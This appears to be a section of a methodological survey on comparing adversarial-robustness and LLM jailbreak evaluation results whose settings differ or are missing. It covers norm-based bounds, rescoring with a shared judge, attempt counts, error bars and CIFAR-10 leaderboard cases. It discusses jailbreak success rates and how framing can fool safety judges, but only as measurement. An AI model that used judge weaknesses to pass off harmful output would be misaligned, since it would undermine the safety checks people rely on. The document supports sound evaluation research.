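
Rejecting results with missing settings could remove most of a collection and leave an unfair sample. If *Evaluation Cards* kept only the combinations that pass its own basic check, 1,763 of the 50,461 would remain. Developers fill in fewer fields than outsiders, so a strict rule would remove a disproportionate share of developers' own results, and readers could no longer see what the companies had claimed.

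Reuel and colleagues therefore accept partial records and show readers what is missing, without grades or a pass mark. They argue that long forms duplicate work that evaluators have already done for model documentation, and that few people have filled in such forms. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators lose very little by leaving a field empty. A visible gap may embarrass a developer into filling it, but the audit can't show whether that happens.

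Abad and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that every paper on a backdoor attack or defence come with source code. There is little evidence on whether formal checks would help. Some security conferences have committees that test the code behind papers if the researchers submit it. Olszewski and colleagues compared papers from before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced such a committee, and found no statistically significant change in how many released code (p = 0.068). Code that had gone through a committee seemed to work more often, but there were too few cases for a statistical test. Submission was optional, so the study provides little evidence about what a strict requirement would achieve.

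The two positions conflict less if the rule depends on whether a result is old or new. The settings missing from an old paper may be lost, leaving only a partial record. For a new test, the software's log can supply the settings, so a collection can require them with almost no extra work for the evaluator. The required fields should also depend on the type of test. Otherwise, a collection could reject an image classifier's result for lacking a sampling temperature, yet accept a jailbreak result that doesn't report how many attempts the attacker had.

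## What can be concluded when records differ or are incomplete?

When collections accept partial records, readers have to compare results whose settings differ or are unknown. Many of these comparisons still support a conclusion, though often a narrower one than readers might draw from the scores alone. For example, a certificate for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and an attack result for another at 0.031 can prove that the first network is more robust, which two AutoAttack scores at exactly 8/255 cannot do.

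### Start from the claim

1. Write down the claim, including the attacker and the test data it covers.
2. Mark the field that differs on purpose, such as the model or the attack.
3. Mark the fields that someone has shown not to matter, with the size of the largest effect they found.
4. Treat every other field as one that must match.
5. For each mismatch, look for a bound that carries over, a repair from stored outcomes, or a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the field.
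6. If there is none, run the test again.

How closely records must match depends on the claim being made. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. Suppose one jailbreak scores 65% and another 40%. The claim that the judge counted more successes for the first is descriptive, and it is true whatever the settings were. The claim that the first would also succeed more often on other requests is inferential, and it requires matching estimands and enough data. Calling the first jailbreak "better" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether success rate is the right standard.

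The claim also has to specify which attacks it covers, because the same training can make a network slightly less robust to one type of attack but much more robust across several. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) started with a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ and briefly fine-tuned it against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell from 48.1% to 44.3%, but its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rose from 7.7% to 42.2%.

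A field can be treated as "shown not to matter" only when the gap between two results is larger than the field's measured effect. For one analysis, Croce and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with a much shorter attack, and the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. A reader can ignore that difference if two similar networks are five points apart, but not if they are 0.3 points apart. The evidence also applies only to the kinds of network tested. Random restarts hardly matter for most adversarially trained networks, but they lowered the k-winners-take-all defence's score by 11 points.

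### Bounds that carry over

Suppose every change in a set Δ₁ is also in a larger set Δ₂. An image that the network labels correctly under every change in Δ₂ then also survives every change in Δ₁, so:

$$\Delta_1 \subseteq \Delta_2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta_2) \le \mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta_1)$$

The same reasoning works for the attacker's knowledge and goal. With all other settings equal, these bounds follow:

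| Known result | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attack at 4/255 leaves 66% | Robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 66% |
| A verifier certifies 36% at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least 36% |
| A black-box attack leaves 50% | Robust accuracy against a white-box attacker is at most 50% |
| A targeted attack leaves 60% | Robust accuracy against an untargeted attacker is at most 60% |

None of these rules works in reverse. If an attack at 8/255 leaves 44% accuracy, robust accuracy at 4/255 could be higher or lower than 44%.

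For different norms, the reader first has to check whether one set of changes really contains the other. Any change δ to d pixel values satisfies:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A perturbation δ of an input with d values satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The ℓ2 norm equals the lower bound if only one value changes, and the upper bound if all values change by the same amount. An ℓ2 budget therefore fits inside an ℓ∞ budget only if ε₂ ≤ ε∞, and an ℓ∞ budget fits inside an ℓ2 budget only if √d · ε∞ ≤ ε₂. Neither standard CIFAR-10 budget fits inside the other, because ε₂ (0.5) lies between ε∞ (about 0.031) and √d · ε∞ (about 1.74). This remains true when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because every value can still move by at least 0.5 in one direction.

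According to Croce and Hein, researchers choose their budgets so that no norm's set of allowed perturbations contains another's. For instance, the ℓ1 budget is usually 12, but it would have to exceed 96 for the ℓ1 set to contain the ℓ∞ set. Accuracy under one of these norms therefore doesn't bound accuracy under another.

When less common budgets are combined, one can contain the other. One of the two union settings in *S2O*, the training paper mentioned earlier, combines ℓ∞ 2/255 with ℓ2 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget already allows it. The ℓ∞ attack may still find failures that the ℓ2 attack missed, but the true union accuracy is the same as the true accuracy under the ℓ2 budget alone.

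Two certificates can also imply a third. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) works out what follows if one image has certificates for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. No ℓ2 change smaller than this can alter the label:

$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this gives about 0.22, less than half the standard ℓ2 budget. For a linear classifier, the same two certificates would guarantee about 0.61. Croce and Hein suggest the linear result as a rule of thumb for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. It isn't proven for those networks, so a record shouldn't list 0.61 as certified.

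Rankings are even harder to transfer than bounds. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of change necessarily reduces robustness to another, and reports similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network's lead under ℓ∞ is therefore weak evidence at best that it would lead under ℓ1.

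### Several attacks on one network

If several attacks target the same network with the same images and threat model, each result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and so the lowest one is too. Outcomes for each image give a bound that is at least as tight. Let s be 1 if the network still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a s_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i}$$

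The middle term counts only images that survive every attack, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it. For k-winners-take-all under AutoAttack, it is 18.50%, about two points below the accuracy under the best single attack. Like union accuracy, it can't be calculated from the separate totals alone.

An attack only counts if it stays within the perturbation budget, so the near-zero robust accuracy from the faulty attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" should be excluded. The corrected figure of 11% comes from only 100 images. The attack succeeded on 89 of them, which by itself proves only that robust accuracy on a test set of 10,000 is at most 99.11%. If the 100 images were a random sample, 11% is a good estimate for the whole set, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

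Once someone has found a stronger attack, later comparisons should use its result. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose reported 99% fell to 80% under a later attack. New defences should be compared with the 80% figure.

Upper bounds alone can't prove which of two networks is more robust. If attacks leave network A with 44% accuracy and network B with 52%, their true robust accuracies could be 43% and 20%. A proof requires a lower bound for one network that exceeds the upper bound for the other. Two results from the same strong attack are still useful evidence, especially if both networks are of a type on which that attack has proved reliable.

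### Repairs from stored outcomes

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces instance-level data, which evaluators routinely discard after computing the overall score. As a result, many mismatches between records can't be resolved later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. Three repairs are possible when the logs are available.

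**One judge for all responses.** If two labs used different judges, anyone with the saved responses can score them all again with one judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, shows how much the choice matters. The number of responses that a judge flags depends on its precision and its recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

$$\text{flagged} = \text{real successes} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

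Gao measured a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for a specialised safety classifier, so the classifier would flag about 117 responses for every 100 real successes. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would flag six or seven responses for every 100 real successes.

Gao recommends correcting the attack success rate for precision, which works well for the classifier. But like the correction described earlier, it can't add back missed successes, so the judge with the lowest recall would still find only six of the 100. To account for missed successes, the correction also has to divide by recall. Precision and recall should both be measured on labelled responses with a similar share of successes.

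Even a shared judge can favour one attack. When Gao added harmless framing around unchanged harmful text, the chat-model judges changed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. An attack that produces answers with polite disclaimers could therefore score lower than an equally harmful one without them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that averaging several judges doesn't solve this, so each attack needs some human labels of its own.

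**Equal numbers of attempts.** Suppose one lab sampled K responses to a request, c of them successful, and another lab sampled only k. The first lab's record can show how often k responses, drawn at random from its K, would include at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{K-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k}$$

If five of 100 responses to a request are successes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 42%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives a success rate for ten attempts without any new queries. This method requires independent samples, and the number of attempts can't exceed the number of responses recorded per request.

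If each prompt builds on the previous response, the order matters, so the reader has to take the first k attempts instead. Nguyen and colleagues point out that early stopping can also make the recalculated rate too low. If the search ended at the first response its own judge scored as a success, a stricter judge may reject that response, and there are no later ones to check.

Two labs that used different but overlapping sets of test items can compare their results on the items they share. For example, someone with an outcome for each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images can calculate accuracy on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses, because Croce and colleagues published the IDs of those images. The result describes only the shared items, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

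OpenEval's format suits all three repairs. It keeps the original question separate from the text the model received, and it allows several scores for one response, so a new judge's verdict can be recorded alongside the old one.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a share p of n independent items succeeds, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% of 10,000 images and 50% of 50 prompts, this gives:

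$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

The standard errors are 0.46 percentage points for the image result and 7.1 for the prompt result. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the margins of error are about one point and 14 points respectively. The standard error formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, it gives an error of zero, although a true rate of nearly 6% would still produce no successes one time in twenty.

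A comparison is more precise if both results cover the same items, because some images or requests are hard for everyone. With a correlation ρ between the outcomes, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

For two success rates near 50% on the same 50 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes reduces the standard error of the difference from the 10 points calculated earlier to 7.1. Miller calls this reduction "free", but calculating it requires the outcome for each prompt, or at least the correlation.

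For outcomes that are either success or failure, researchers can use McNemar's test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains clearly. It ignores the items on which both results agree. If neither side is really better, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose attack X succeeds on 28 of 50 requests and attack Y on 20. The same totals can hide very different evidence:

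| Only X succeeds | Only Y succeeds | Both succeed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 0.185 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the attacks were equally good. The first row is strong evidence for X, and the second is weak evidence.

Repeated responses to the same request don't count as extra test items. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Suppose a lab samples 100 responses to each of 50 requests, and half of all 5,000 responses succeed. The simple formula, which assumes independence, gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the requests' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, the correct figure is about 4.1 points. The simple formula also gives too small an error when a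 test contains groups of similar questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

A ranking of many models or attacks needs another correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Eight attacks form 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look different on average even if all eight attacks were equally good. *evalci* tests every pair and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. In Holm's method, one of its two options, the smallest of 28 p-values must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, to count as significant.

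### Missing fields

If a setting is missing, the reader can list the values it might have had and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. This is safer than assuming a common default.

If an attack success rate (ASR) counts a goal as achieved when any of K attempts succeeds, the average single-attempt rate is between the reported rate divided by K and the reported rate itself. The lower bound holds because each achieved goal requires at least one successful attempt out of K. An ASR of 30% with "somewhere between 1 and 50 attempts" therefore means an average single-attempt rate between 0.6% and 30%.

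Generation Exploitation's 0.89 success rate comes from 392 responses per request, so the success rate for a single response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 89%. GCG's 31% falls within that range. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Generation Exploitation's sampling, single responses succeeded only about 20% of the time under most settings. This suggests GCG might do better in an equal comparison, although the rerun didn't include GCG.

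Some missing fields, such as temperature, give no such limits, because the unknown value could have raised or lowered the score. In the experiments described earlier, changing the target model's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points, so a 50-point gap would probably remain if the temperatures matched, but a 10-point gap might not. If the judge's error rates are unknown, even a large gap may only reflect differences in the judge's errors on the two attacks.

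### Five CIFAR-10 records

The first four of the five records below come from the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found for each network. Rebuffi and Gowal led the papers behind the first three networks, which share an architecture. Record 5 is the "student" network that Melis and colleagues designed for verification.

| Record | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | ε (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy |
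|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuffi | extra data | 8/255 | at most 66.56% |
| 2 | Gowal | extra data | 8/255 | at most 65.87% |
| 3 | Rebuffi | synthetic | 8/255 | at most 64.20% |
| 4 | k-winners-take-all | not needed here | 0.031 or 8/255 | at most 7.40% |
| 5 | Student | not needed here | 8/255 | at least 35.84% |

Records 1 and 3 are suitable for testing whether extra data helped more than synthetic images, because the networks come from the same paper and differ mainly in their training images. The attacks may not match exactly, but for the top three leaderboard entries, attacks beyond AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The gap between the two networks is 2.36 points, about 3.5 times its standard error even without pairing. The network trained with extra data therefore very probably withstands these attacks better on new images too. The extra data are the likely reason,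 but with only one network of each kind, chance differences in training could account for part of the gap.

**Is Rebuffi's network better than Gowal's?** Rebuffi's network (record 1) withstands attack on 69 more of these 10,000 images than Gowal's (record 2). This gap of 0.69 points is barely larger than its unpaired standard error of 0.67, so an unpaired comparison can't show which network would do better on new images. A paired comparison could. McNemar's test would find a significant difference if the two networks' outcomes differ on fewer than about 1,240 images. The leaderboard doesn't store outcomes for each image, but anyone can download both networks and compute them.

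**Is the student more robust than k-winners-take-all?** The student is more robust, and this is the strongest conclusion even though the fields match worst here. The detail missing from record 4 makes no difference, because if the attack used 0.031, the upper bound of 7.40% also holds at the slightly larger 8/255. The student's lower bound of 35.84% is far above that. The number of test images hardly matters, because even with 1,000 images for each network, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.7 points.

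**Is Rebuffi's network more robust than the student?** We can't tell from records 1 and 5, because the true robust accuracy of Rebuffi's network could be above or below 35.84%. It does withstand AutoAttack far more often, with 66.58% accuracy under attack compared with the student's 36.69%. More attacks could lower the 66.58% figure but could never prove that it is close to the true value. That would take a certificate, and verifiers failed on all ten images tested for the student's much less accurate teacher.

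### When only a rerun helps

Stored outcomes can't show what a model would have done under other settings. If two labs used different temperatures, system prompts or model versions, rescoring the saved responses doesn't remove that difference. Rescoring also doesn't help if the lists of requests don't overlap, if one attack needs more attempts than anyone stored, or if nobody adapted the attack to one of the defences.

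Saved images from an attack at 8/255 can only partly replace a test at 4/255. Some of the successful ones may lie within 4/255 of the original image, and each of these proves that the model fails at the smaller budget. The rest don't show whether the model would withstand an attack at 4/255, because the 8/255 attack wasn't set up to find smaller changes.

If one record is complete, rerunning the other model under the same settings is enough to compare them. If both records lack an important setting, both models need a new test. If a model that needs retesting was hosted and its provider has withdrawn it, the test is impossible and the two scores have to remain separate results.
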